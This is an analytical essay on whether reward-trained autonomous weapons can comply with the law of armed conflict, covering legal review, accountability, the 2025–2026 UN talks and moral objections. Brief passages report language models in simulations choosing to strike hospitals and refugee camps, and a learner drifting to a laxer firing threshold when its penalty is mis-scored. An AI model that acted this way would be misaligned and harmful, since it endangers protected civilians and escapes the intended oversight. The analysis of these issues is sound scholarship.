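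Understanding, predicting and explaining are different abilities, and the argument is weaker for prediction than for explanation. Engineers can often predict how a trained network will behave within a tested range of conditions, even when they cannot explain a particular action. The prohibition concerns whether a weapon can be directed and its effects limited, and prediction matters most for both. A policy may be a blind weapon if nobody has tested it in conditions like those of its use, but it is not obviously one if it no longer changes and testers have measured its error rate in such conditions.

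Explanation still matters because it helps predict how a policy will behave in new conditions. If engineers discover that a policy recognises surrender by detecting two raised hands, they can predict without testing that it will shoot a surrendering man whose broken arm keeps him from raising both. Without such an explanation, the reviewer has only the cases that testers thought of.

The ICRC is also sceptical of probabilistic predictions, at least for swarms whose members interact in complex ways. Gunners too can predict only statistically where artillery shells will land, so probability alone cannot be the objection. But shells scatter around a point the gunners chose, so an error usually means a miss by some distance. A recognition error can send an accurate weapon to a different person altogether, and a commander who knows the error rate still does not know who that will be.

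### Comparing machines with real soldiers

If results decide the matter, the machine's results need a standard of comparison. Lena Trabucco and Heller argue in *Beyond the Ban* (2022) that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees clearly, reasons well and stays calm. Trabucco and Heller instead compare autonomous weapons with soldiers as research describes them, whose perception and reasoning are impaired by bias, fear, anger and exhaustion.

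A 2006 survey by the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team supports part of this account. The team asked 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines serving in Iraq about their treatment of noncombatants.

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Noncombatants should receive dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 55% | 40% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
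| Had faced an ethical situation in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

In both groups, 17% agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants by needlessly damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreatment.

These answers are strong evidence against assuming that people with moral faculties will use them well, but weaker evidence about machines. The survey measured attitudes and reported conduct, mostly short of killing, among troops in one war at an especially violent time. It does not include a rate of unlawful attacks. A machine does not get angry, but it may shoot a surrendering man whom almost any soldier would have spared. To compare a weapon with soldiers, researchers would have to put both through the same encounters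 and count the same errors.

The comparison can also have a limited legal role when a commander chooses between available means, because Article 57 requires the choice that minimises civilian harm. If soldiers would probably kill ten civilians in clearing a building and a machine would probably kill two, that difference counts heavily in favour of the machine, provided that using it is otherwise lawful, but it does not make an unlawful attack lawful.

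The answers about reporting comrades also matter for enforcement, because investigators often depend on witnesses from the same unit, many of whom would stay silent. A weapon could automatically record its sensor images and choices, but the record would help only if investigators could obtain it from the force that owns the weapon.

### Reviewing a weapon that changes

The legal review that Article 36 requires can end in conditional approval, for example for use only against warships in a stated area and for no longer than six hours. The United States, which has not joined the Protocol, reviews its weapons under its own policy.

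Approving a rifle design covers thousands of rifles because they all work in the same way. Approving a trained policy can likewise cover every copy if the developer freezes the policy, so that each copy responds to a given input as the tested version did. The reviewer then needs to identify the exact version, the sensors it uses and the conditions of the tests.

A weapon that goes on learning in the field is a different case, because the reviewer has approved behaviour that may soon disappear. Suppose a weapon earns 10 points for a lawful hit and loses 100 for hitting a protected person. As shown earlier, an ideal learner would fire only when it was more than 91% sure. In the field, its scorer detects only 40% of the civilians it hits, and the others score zero. The average penalty for such a mistake falls to 40 points, and the threshold becomes

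40 ÷ (10 + 40) = 0.8

The change in threshold raises the share of attacks that would hit a protected person from one in eleven to one in five. Nobody has altered the reward, so a reviewer who compared the scoring rule with the approved version would find no difference.

The ICRC therefore considers a new review necessary when machine learning changes how a weapon selects or attacks targets. The experts' draft of December 2025 has a similar provision for modifications with a "significant impact". The GGE on LAWS also proposed that states prevent a system from significantly changing its mission parameters, including through real-time learning, without human intervention.

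The word "significant" leaves a loophole that a developer could use unintentionally. If ten successive updates each raise the rate of unlawful attacks by 10%, none may seem significant, but together they multiply the rate by about 2.6. Reviewers can close the loophole by comparing each update with the version they last approved instead of with the previous update. They could also let the weapon collect data in the field but learn only at a base, where testers can examine the new policy before any copy of the weapon receives it.

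### Who answers for the result

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow asked who could be held responsible when an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmer may have warned that the machine could attack the wrong targets, in which case those who used it accepted the risk. And the more a system learns for itself, the less its programmer can predict or control its choices. The commanding officer ordered the mission, but Sparrow thought it unfair to blame him for the machine's own choices. The machine could not be responsible either, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer. Since he held that a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in such cases, he concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

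Reward training narrows part of this gap because people chose what the machine would be rewarded for, even if it found its own way to earn the reward. If the reward for a hit equals the penalty for killing a civilian, an ideal learner will fire whenever it estimates that the target is more likely than not to be lawful. A designer who understood the formula accepted that standard, and a file records the numbers. Other people chose the mix of civilians and fighters in the simulation, approved the weapon for certain conditions, or launched it outside those conditions. An inquiry can ask each of these people what they knew and why they decided as they did.

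However, a designer's criminal guilt would depend on what they intended or knew, not only on the penalty they chose. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, the war crime of attacking civilians requires someone to have intentionally directed the attack at them. For an attack that causes excessive harm, the accused must have known that the harm would be clearly excessive. A designer who set a low penalty years earlier, in peacetime and with no particular war in mind, would be hard to convict of either crime. Prosecutors would have a better case against a commander who kept launching a weapon after reports that it was shooting prisoners.

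Some deaths would leave nobody to blame. The designers may have chosen a cautious penalty, the testers worked carefully and the commander respected every condition, yet the weapon may have learned a wrong rule that none of them could reasonably have foreseen. Heller has a good reply here, because he insists on comparing machines with real soldiers. A soldier who kills a civilian through an honest and reasonable mistake commits no war crime, and few people conclude that armies may not use soldiers. Sparrow could answer that the soldier was at least a person whom others could question and, if he had been careless, blame.

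A party to the conflict can still be responsible for such a death, even if no guilty individual is found. Article 91 of the Protocol makes each party responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and liable for compensation if it has violated the rules. Because liability requires a violation, a reasonable mistake may leave the family with no legal claim.

### Why a penalty is not a punishment

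One could argue that the training method itself could fill Sparrow's gap. A machine trained by reward changes its behaviour when it receives negative numbers. If the purpose of punishment is to deter and reform, people could punish such a machine after it kills a civilian by penalising it until it stops doing so, and it would not need to suffer in order to learn.

This argument is right that punishment and training penalties can have a similar effect on later behaviour, but it leaves out that a court also condemns an offender for what he has done. Most training penalties are given for choices in a simulation, before the weapon has harmed anyone. A penalty of −100 expresses no condemnation and is used in the same calculation as a reward of +10.

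Deterrence also works differently for machines. The threat of prison may deter a soldier from murder. Past penalties have shaped what a weapon with a frozen policy does, but the weapon has stopped learning, so announcing a larger penalty would change nothing until somebody trained it again.

If one of a thousand identical drones kills a farmer, the developer will want to correct all thousand, including the 999 that harmed nobody. This is a sensible product recall, but treating people the same way would be collective punishment.

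Calling the recall a punishment could also do harm if people then stopped demanding that somebody answer for the farmer's death. The people who chose the numbers, approved the weapon and launched it would have reason to welcome that. Under the GGE on LAWS's draft, responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines.

### Where the UN talks stand

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly affirmed in its resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) that international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons. The expert group was responsible for determining what the law requires of their users.

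The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its chair told a preparatory meeting that the agreed text requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict. States did not agree on what those words mean, though they seem to support the Red Cross reading. Before the adoption, Turkey said for the record, according to another United Nations transcript, that references to human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control over a weapon. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is important and that each state should decide what form it takes.

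The text also became weaker in the final stages. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists several cuts and says that some states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on changes. The earlier wording is in the December draft and in the July 2026 draft that the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes.

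| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final report, according to Human Rights Watch |
|---|---|---|
| Stages covered | Design, development and use | References to design and development removed |
| Body of law | International law, in particular humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Reference removed |
| How the weapon functions | Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | These references removed |

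Removing the reference to design and development matters most for training by reward, because people choose the scores and the simulated situations at that stage. Article 36 still applies then for states that have joined the Protocol, but the agreed text no longer contains the instruction for developers to take its limits into account when they build the system. Because the reference to explainability was also removed, the ICRC cannot cite the report as agreement with its argument about opaque weapons. The July draft already lacked the ban the ICRC had requested on weapons that target people.

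The report does at least make it harder to avoid the subject by relabelling a weapon. The chair explained in the United Nations transcript that the group's description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A system still falls under the description if users name a class of targets, such as tanks, and the system selects which ones to attack.

The treaty's review conference took up the report in November 2026. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The conference decides by consensus, so any of its 128 states can block a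 decision.

The talks ended early on 21 November with a compromise. A group of governmental experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty remained possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, and noted that the month before, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations on an instrument. Some observers told Reuters that states should be ready to consider a separate process in which no single government has a veto.

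A reviewer who must decide on a weapon before 2028 will therefore probably apply the existing treaties and customary law. Those rules support more than one answer on how much judgement a commander may leave to the machine, so the reviewer should state in the approval which answer it relies on.

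## Whether lawful behaviour without moral reasoning is enough

Suppose a weapon trained by reward never attacks a protected person, never causes excessive harm, and calls off every attack it should. Suppose also that lawyers settle on the permissive reading of the law, so that commanders may leave these choices to the machine. Many people would still object to letting it kill. No real weapon performs this well, but the assumption separates objections to a machine's mistakes from objections to letting a machine kill at all.

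### Conforming to a rule and following it

A driver whose car cannot exceed the speed limit conforms to the limit, but she follows it only if she keeps her speed down because she accepts the rule.

Kevin Schieman's *LAWS and the Law* (2022) applies this distinction to autonomous weapons, using an account by the philosopher Paul Boghossian. On that account, an agent follows a rule if it accepts the rule, its action conforms to the rule, and its acceptance explains the action and makes it rational. Schieman notes that while he types at his desk he conforms to countless possible rules, including one that requires shoes at the computer and one against unjustified killing. He isn't following either, because neither explains what he is doing.

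The rule against attacking the wounded helps explain why a reward-trained weapon spares a wounded man, because the designers, not the weapon, accepted the rule and wrote a penalty to match. The link between rule and behaviour is closer in a weapon with an ethical governor, where a stored prohibition directly blocks the attack, but the governor cannot choose whether to apply the prohibition, just as a computer cannot choose whether to carry out its next instruction. Schieman contrasts such instructions with a household rule about rinsing dishes, which a child can disobey and face consequences. It is hard to see how something that could never reject a rule could accept one.

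Schieman argues that a machine that learns only from examples of lawful conduct would not learn that deliberately targeting civilians is always illegal. At best, it would learn a similar rule, such as that targeting them is illegal other things being equal. The difference might show only when a civilian's death would bring an unusually large military gain, and tests could easily miss it. Perfect conformity would remove this worry, but nobody can confirm that a real weapon conforms perfectly. With people, knowing that someone accepts a rule is one reason to expect them to follow it in untested situations.

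Schieman gives three reasons why following the law is also harder than it looks. One is that legal rules vary: some are very specific and others abstract, and they may command, forbid or permit. Permissions fit reward training badly, because a score of +10 for an attack that the law merely allows teaches the machine to seek such attacks.

Another difficulty is that legal terms shift in meaning. Article 57(4) of Additional Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" at sea and in the air. What this requires depends almost entirely on the word "reasonable", whose meaning may differ between communities. Schieman finds the same problem when he tells his son not to hit people. He means something closer to "never hit a person unless they are physically harming you", and struggles to spell out all the exceptions.

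The remaining difficulty is that nobody can apply one rule without working out what it is for and how it fits with the others. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously", which lawyers have generally read as a ban on assassination, although a newcomer could not learn this from the wording alone. Schieman also describes rules of engagement that let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles that appeared to be giving medical care, because fighters used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. He considers this legally justifiable, but Article 41 would still protect a wounded man inside.

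These difficulties are greatest for a machine that must work out the law for itself. A machine that only has to conform can use answers people have already worked out, as Maathuis's agents did with their table of 54 cases. Those answers don't cover new situations, and Schieman wrote that trained networks struggled to generalise beyond the cases they knew. He added that progress could be sudden, and general-purpose models can now handle a far wider range of tasks than they could in 2022. His doubt therefore justifies testing a particular weapon on unfamiliar cases, but not assuming that it will fail them.

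Schieman admits some sympathy with the reply that armies need only compliance. He writes that if machines complied with the law without referring to it, everyone in a war might be considerably better off than with human soldiers, but he does not resolve the question.

### The bad man and the law

Legal philosophers debated a version of this question long before anyone proposed autonomous weapons. In his 1897 lecture *The Path of the Law*, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised anyone who wanted to know only the law to look at it as a bad man would. The bad man cares nothing for right and wrong but wants to stay out of prison and keep his money. To him, the law is a set of predictions about what the courts will do.

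A weapon trained by reward resembles the bad man because a rule affects its behaviour only through the penalty for breaking it. But the bad man knows that courts can punish him, whereas the weapon's finished policy need not predict any penalty, since penalties already shaped its behaviour during training.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that this picture leaves out people who accept the rules and use them as standards to guide their own conduct and criticise others. A fine and a tax can take the same amount of money, he noted, but only the fine marks the conduct as an offence. The bad man sees no difference between them. In a reward function, the penalty for a civilian's death works like a tax. A high enough penalty can stop the conduct altogether, but it doesn't mark the conduct as wrong.

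Hart held that a legal system can exist if its officials accept its basic rules and ordinary people generally obey, whatever their motives. By analogy, the law of armed conflict could survive the use of machines that don't accept its rules, provided that commanders, designers and reviewers treated those rules as standards to meet, rather than weighing the penalties for breaking them against the benefits.

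The analogy has a weak point, because soldiers, unlike ordinary subjects of the law, are often the only people present who could object to an unlawful order or testify about it afterwards. If machines replaced them, the law would depend entirely on people further away.

### Whether rules can capture moral judgement

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser looked for objections that no improvement in technology could remove. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015) sets out one of them as a short argument:

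1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can codify moral judgement, which means reducing it to a complete list of principles.
2. Nobody can codify moral judgement.
3. Therefore, a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

The second premise has respectable support. John McDowell argued that however subtle a moral code was, there would be cases in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". Jonathan Dancy went further, arguing that moral judgement responds to the particulars of each case and does not rest on general principles at all.

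The first premise is weaker. Philosophical Disquisitions objects that it overlooks machine learning, in which a system infers its own principles from many sample cases. Reward training is a method of this kind. The people who score the machine's choices can judge case by case, as Dancy thinks people do anyway, without stating a principle behind each score. However, the machine may learn a different pattern from the one they had in mind.

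Purves and colleagues claim that their objection, if correct, holds for all future AI. Philosophical Disquisitions calls the assumptions behind this deeply uncertain and notes that claims about what AI can never do tend to be disproven. A weapon may also be able to follow the law without moral judgement. If we assume it does so perfectly, the argument about codification cannot show that anyone will die wrongly. At most it shows that the machine reached the right result without moral judgement, and a further argument is needed to explain why that is bad.

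### Killing for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues distinguish between getting the facts wrong, carrying out a sound decision badly, and failing to be guided by the right moral considerations. They concede that machines may make fewer mistakes of fact and execution than people. But a machine cannot act for moral reasons, so on their view something remains wrong even when it hits the right target.

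One argument that lawful behaviour is not enough uses examples of soldiers. A sociopath who cannot respond to moral reasons might kill only lawful targets, and so might a racist who enlisted to kill people he hates. An army that deliberately recruited such men would disturb most people, even if the men never broke a rule. Philosophers in the just war tradition, which concerns when and how to fight, have long called for right intention as well as right conduct. A machine has no hatred, so it is more like the sociopath than the racist.

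Philosophical Disquisitions tests the view with a hypothetical choice between a soldier and a machine. The soldier has sound moral judgement but selects the wrong target 20% of the time, because he is slow and misreads the situation. The machine cannot act on moral reasons and selects the wrong target 5% of the time. Choosing the soldier for the quality of his reasons would mean 15 more wrong targets in 100 attacks, which would be hard to explain to the victims' families.

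Purves and colleagues treat a machine's inability to act for the right reasons as a serious consideration against using it, but one that a large enough moral advantage can outweigh. Their example is a landmine that could tell combatants from civilians. The objection applies to this mine because it would choose whom to kill without the right reasons, but not to an ordinary mine, which makes no choice. Yet they accept that the discriminating mine would be better at sparing civilians.

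The landmine example also raises the question of whose reasons count. When a gunner fires a shell, only the gunner's reasons matter. If a commander sends a weapon against warships to stop an invasion, his reason may likewise cover every ship it sinks. This is less convincing the more the machine chooses among people the commander has never considered. He has a reason to kill enemy soldiers in a valley, but he may have none to kill one soldier instead of another, which is often true of a bomber crew too.

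The argument remains contested. In *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (2024), James Simpson argues that there is very good reason to think it unsound. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, two of whom helped develop the argument, acknowledge that critics of autonomous weapons have struggled to explain why it should matter greatly whether a machine or a human kills a combatant.

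### Respect for the person killed

Robert Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, looks for the explanation in the relationship between the killer and the person killed. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that whatever someone does intentionally to another person must be "aimed at him as a subject". Even in war, an attacker must treat the enemy as a person, and recognise what makes him liable to attack or protects him from it. On this view, the ban on attacking civilians expresses what one person owes another, as well as helping to reduce deaths.

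If a machine decides to attack, the relationship between attacker and target is missing. Sparrow writes that in some fundamental sense no one decides whether the target should live or die. This objection would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake, and to attacks on enemy soldiers as well as civilians.

Sparrow then identifies the weakness in his own argument, which is that it treats the robot as the killer. A robot that is not a moral agent may be only a tool, in which case the relationship is between the target and the officer who launched the robot. That officer may not know who will die, but neither does a missile officer who fires at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away or someone who lays a mine. If those weapons are compatible with respect, not knowing the victim cannot by itself rule out an autonomous weapon.

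Sparrow therefore argues, more modestly, that what counts as respectful treatment depends partly on shared conventions, which can still bind people. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes him no suffering, yet it is a war crime because of what it expresses. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people, and interprets this as a widespread belief that such killing treats people like vermin. He admits that an argument from convention is much weaker than critics might prefer, but thinks it is enough to justify a treaty ban.

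Simpson and Müller (2015) reply in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that conventions change. Shoppers disliked self-checkout machines until they got used to them, and few people now regard artillery as a disrespectful way to kill. Simpson and Müller expect the horror of robots to fade too, as robots become part of ordinary life.

Familiarity does not always have this effect. Sparrow gives the example of chemical weapons, which people came to regard as evil in themselves after a period of argument, and his comparison with corpses suggests that some demands of respect are very stable. History doesn't show whether people will come to accept autonomous weapons, as they did artillery, or condemn them, as they did gas. Public hostility may also reflect a belief that the machines will make mistakes. To isolate the objection about respect, a survey would have to ask people about a weapon they believed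 to be perfectly accurate.

### Mercy when killing is lawful

George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, describes in *Looking Back on the Spanish War* an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench in full view, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell writes that he did not shoot, partly because he had come to shoot at fascists, and a man holding up his trousers was visibly a fellow creature.

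The man had not surrendered and was not wounded, so the law would have allowed Orwell to fire. A weapon that perfectly followed the law could have killed him, and training would have pushed it to do so if its score included points for attacking combatants. The law of armed conflict sets a minimum standard, which human soldiers sometimes exceed for reasons not found in any rule.

Designers could reproduce part of this by awarding no points for killing an isolated soldier who poses no immediate threat, or by requiring the weapon to spare him. Such a rule might save more lives than occasional acts of mercy, because it would apply every time. It would not be mercy in Orwell's sense, since the machine would be applying a policy that someone else had chosen, but the difference would probably not matter to the soldier who was spared. The harder problem is that nobody can list in advance everything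 a soldier might see that would make him hold his fire.

Duncan MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, considers a comparable case in the courtroom. A human interviewer rates an offender's remorse from one to ten, and a machine gives lighter sentences for higher ratings. MacIntosh suggests that people might come to find this good enough, because law and morality leave a lot of latitude. However, his machine depends on a person who can recognise remorse, and an autonomous weapon has no such interviewer.

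The loss of mercy also has to be weighed against the loss of rage. Soldiers can spare lawful targets out of pity, but they can also kill prisoners out of anger. No one knows how often one happens compared with the other, and records of unlawful killings would not help because they leave out people whom soldiers could lawfully have shot but let go.

### A fair share of the risk

The best-known argument for autonomous weapons is that they do not feel fear, anger or exhaustion, so they could fire only at the most clearly hostile targets. But in a campaign that depends on winning over local people, robots might alienate them and so prolong the fighting, even if every shot were lawful.

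Sparrow objects to judging a weapon by whether it does better than soldiers. An army that negligently killed two civilians for every ten combatants could not excuse itself by pointing out that others usually kill three. It has a duty to each civilian not to kill her negligently at all. On his view, comparing totals makes sense only to someone who thinks the number of deaths is all that matters.

Simpson and Müller try to defend the machines without making that assumption. They compare weapons with other engineered systems, each of which has a "tolerance level", the reliability it ought to achieve. A town might require a bridge to withstand any flood except one expected once in 300 years. If such a flood destroys it, people may die without anyone being to blame, because a stronger bridge would have taken resources from better uses.

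But a bridge serves the people who cross it, whereas an autonomous weapon protects one country's soldiers and puts another country's civilians at risk. Simpson and Müller decide when that is fair by adapting a set of policies for 20 million people, each of whom initially faces a 1 in 500,000 risk of death.

| Policy | What happens to the risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
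| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, but 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, and 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F causes fewer deaths than E but makes a million people five times worse off to benefit the rest. Policy G is also unequal, but it leaves nobody worse off. Policy H would be fairer than G and cause the same number of deaths, but autonomous weapons cannot spread the risk equally because they remove one side's soldiers from danger. Simpson and Müller argue that using such weapons resembles G if they also reduce the danger to civilians.

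Their two conditions are that the weapons expose the other side's civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and that the risk be as low as technology allows. They think some weapons will meet these conditions, especially in the air, under water and in nearly uninhabited regions. They do not claim that a weapon that meets both is permissible all things considered, since it might, for instance, make governments more willing to go to war.

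If a machine halves the risk to civilians in each operation but the army then mounts three times as many operations, the total risk to civilians rises by half.

The average risk can also hide a version of policy F. In an invented example, soldiers would kill 10 of the 100,000 civilians in a city, a risk of 1 in 10,000 for each person. A machine would kill only five, but four of them would be among the 2,000 people who walk with crutches, because it mistakes crutches for rifles. Their risk would be 1 in 500, twenty times higher than with soldiers. Simpson and Müller require those who impose a risk to justify it to each person exposed, and the people on crutches would have good reason to refuse this one. A reviewer therefore needs to know who the victims would be as well as how many.

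Another problem is deciding what to compare the weapon with. Simpson and Müller compare it with a dam that threatens a village less than the floods it prevents. But floods are natural, while the attacking army itself creates the danger that its machines reduce. Sparrow similarly thinks that when civilians say they prefer drones to ground troops, their consent hardly counts, because others have imposed both threats on them. Comparing the machine with soldiers is reasonable if the war is just and an attack will happen anyway, but civilians facing an unjust war can fairly compare it with being left alone.

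None of this shows that developers should stop work. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that states should continue research and not ban the weapons yet, but it does not claim that using them would be right all things considered. Simpson and Müller prefer regulation to a ban. They would have public authorities set the tolerance level and license weapons only after thorough tests.

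### Machines as an ideal of law

MacIntosh makes the bolder claim that the values behind the rule of law require people to hand its administration to machines as far as possible. The rule of law is supposed to replace the will of particular people with principles that apply impartially to all. Human judges, police and soldiers are biased, weak-willed and easily exhausted. A machine could be "tireless" in applying the law, and its designers could write its rules calmly and have others check them for bias.

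He gives the example of a state that wants to arm its allies in a civil war but fears they would also use the weapons to oppress the other side and take revenge for past religious conflicts. Autonomous weapons programmed by the state might win the war without the revenge. He also points out that nobody in a legal system has to master all of it, since police do not write laws and judges do not make arrests. A machine would likewise need only the competence for its own role.

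MacIntosh recognizes that his argument works best if law consists of clear rules that people apply literally. On another view, law is a continuing argument about what the rules mean and whether they fit the case. He thinks machines could take part in that argument too. He imagines one that picks at random from the interpretations put forward in a case, searches past decisions for premises that support its choice, and tries another interpretation if it finds none. He suggests that if the result looks like an ordinary judgment, it may be as good as law can get.

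The imaginary judge conforms to the law without following it. Its written argument might be sound, but it picked its interpretation by chance and found the reasons afterwards. If the losing party showed that the reasoning was weak, the judge would only search for other reasons. A decision about whether to bomb a building is better made by someone whose mind the argument could change.

MacIntosh's ideal also fits explicit rules better than reward training, because citizens can read and dispute a written rule before a machine applies it, but not a trained policy.

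He concedes two points to the critics. He writes that understanding law includes knowing that one should sometimes break it, so a machine that obeyed blindly would not fully understand it. He also concludes that a full moral agent must care whether it achieves its ends. He still thinks an unfeeling machine could do limited work in law and war, so the remaining disagreement is over whether that work can include killing people.

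### What keeps human soldiers within the law

Critics who say that lawful killing needs moral conviction assume that people's conduct in war depends on it. For the ICRC's 2004 study *The Roots of Behaviour in War*, Daniel Muñoz-Rojas and Jean-Jacques Frésard combined findings from social psychology with surveys of fighters in four countries. They found that fighters commonly endorsed humanitarian principles but could still break them. Obedience, group loyalty and the habit of excusing their own acts, for example by citing the enemy's crimes, could all override personal values. The study recommended relying less on moral appeals and more on training, strict orders and effective sanctions.

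Fiona Terry and Brian McQuinn modified that advice in *The Roots of Restraint in War*, written for the ICRC in 2018 and based on research into the Australian and Philippine armies and armed groups in Mali, Colombia and South Sudan. They still considered law vital for setting standards, but concluded that restraint lasts longer when fighters come to see the values behind the rules as part of who they are.

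Neither study was a controlled experiment, and both relied partly on what fighters chose to tell researchers. Still, they count against the idea that conscience alone keeps soldiers within the law. If orders and sanctions account for much of soldiers' lawful behaviour, it is not objectionable that a machine's good behaviour also depends on external controls. A machine also doesn't try to impress comrades or excuse its own conduct.

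A soldier who is told that he will face trial for harming prisoners understands what a prisoner is, and can apply the warning to a captive in circumstances nobody described to him. A training penalty does not give a machine that understanding, so how far the trained behaviour extends to new situations depends on the training cases and the system's design.

The later study's finding about values has no obvious counterpart in a reward-trained weapon. A soldier who regards sparing prisoners as part of who he is may resist when his commander changes the rules. Combat does not change a frozen policy, but a developer can retrain it with a new set of scores to kill prisoners instead of sparing them.

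### Machines that can state moral reasons

Much of this debate took place before machines could discuss what they were doing. Language models can now explain why a hospital is protected or argue both sides of a hard case. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that machines that are generally intelligent and good will have to make moral judgements of their own. If a weapon contained a language model, anyone claiming that nothing in it reasons morally would need a new argument.

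An agent can state a reason without acting for that reason, as MacIntosh's random judge shows. The models that chose to strike hospitals and refugee camps in Drinkall's simulations could almost certainly have explained why such strikes are unlawful. Boghossian's account suggests testing whether the accepted rule explains the behaviour. Testers could change one morally relevant fact, such as whether a man is carrying a stretcher or a rocket launcher, and see whether the action and the stated reason change together. They could also change something irrelevant, such as his clothes, and check that neither changes. The most informative tests would be those in which the system loses points by obeying the rule.

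A system that passed many such tests would come much closer to following rules than a policy that merely avoids penalties, and the argument about codification would be much weaker against it. Purves and colleagues could still say that it does not act for moral reasons if they hold that doing so requires consciousness, and no test of behaviour would settle that. Sparrow's argument from convention would also still apply, since people might consider it just as degrading to be killed by an articulate machine.

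MacIntosh's conditions for a full moral agent are stricter still. Such an agent must choose actions because they are arguably right, justify them when challenged, learn from moral criticism and have ends of its own. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* likewise holds that military robots should be able to respond appropriately when people blame them. A model might convincingly justify its choices and respond to criticism and blame without caring about anything, and a fluent justification could then lead an operator to trust a bad decision.

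A machine that met the conditions could refuse an order it judged wrong, which many armies would regard as a defect. Simpson and Müller also report Sparrow's earlier argument that if such a machine could suffer, sending it to war in place of a soldier would have no moral advantage, because its life would matter too.
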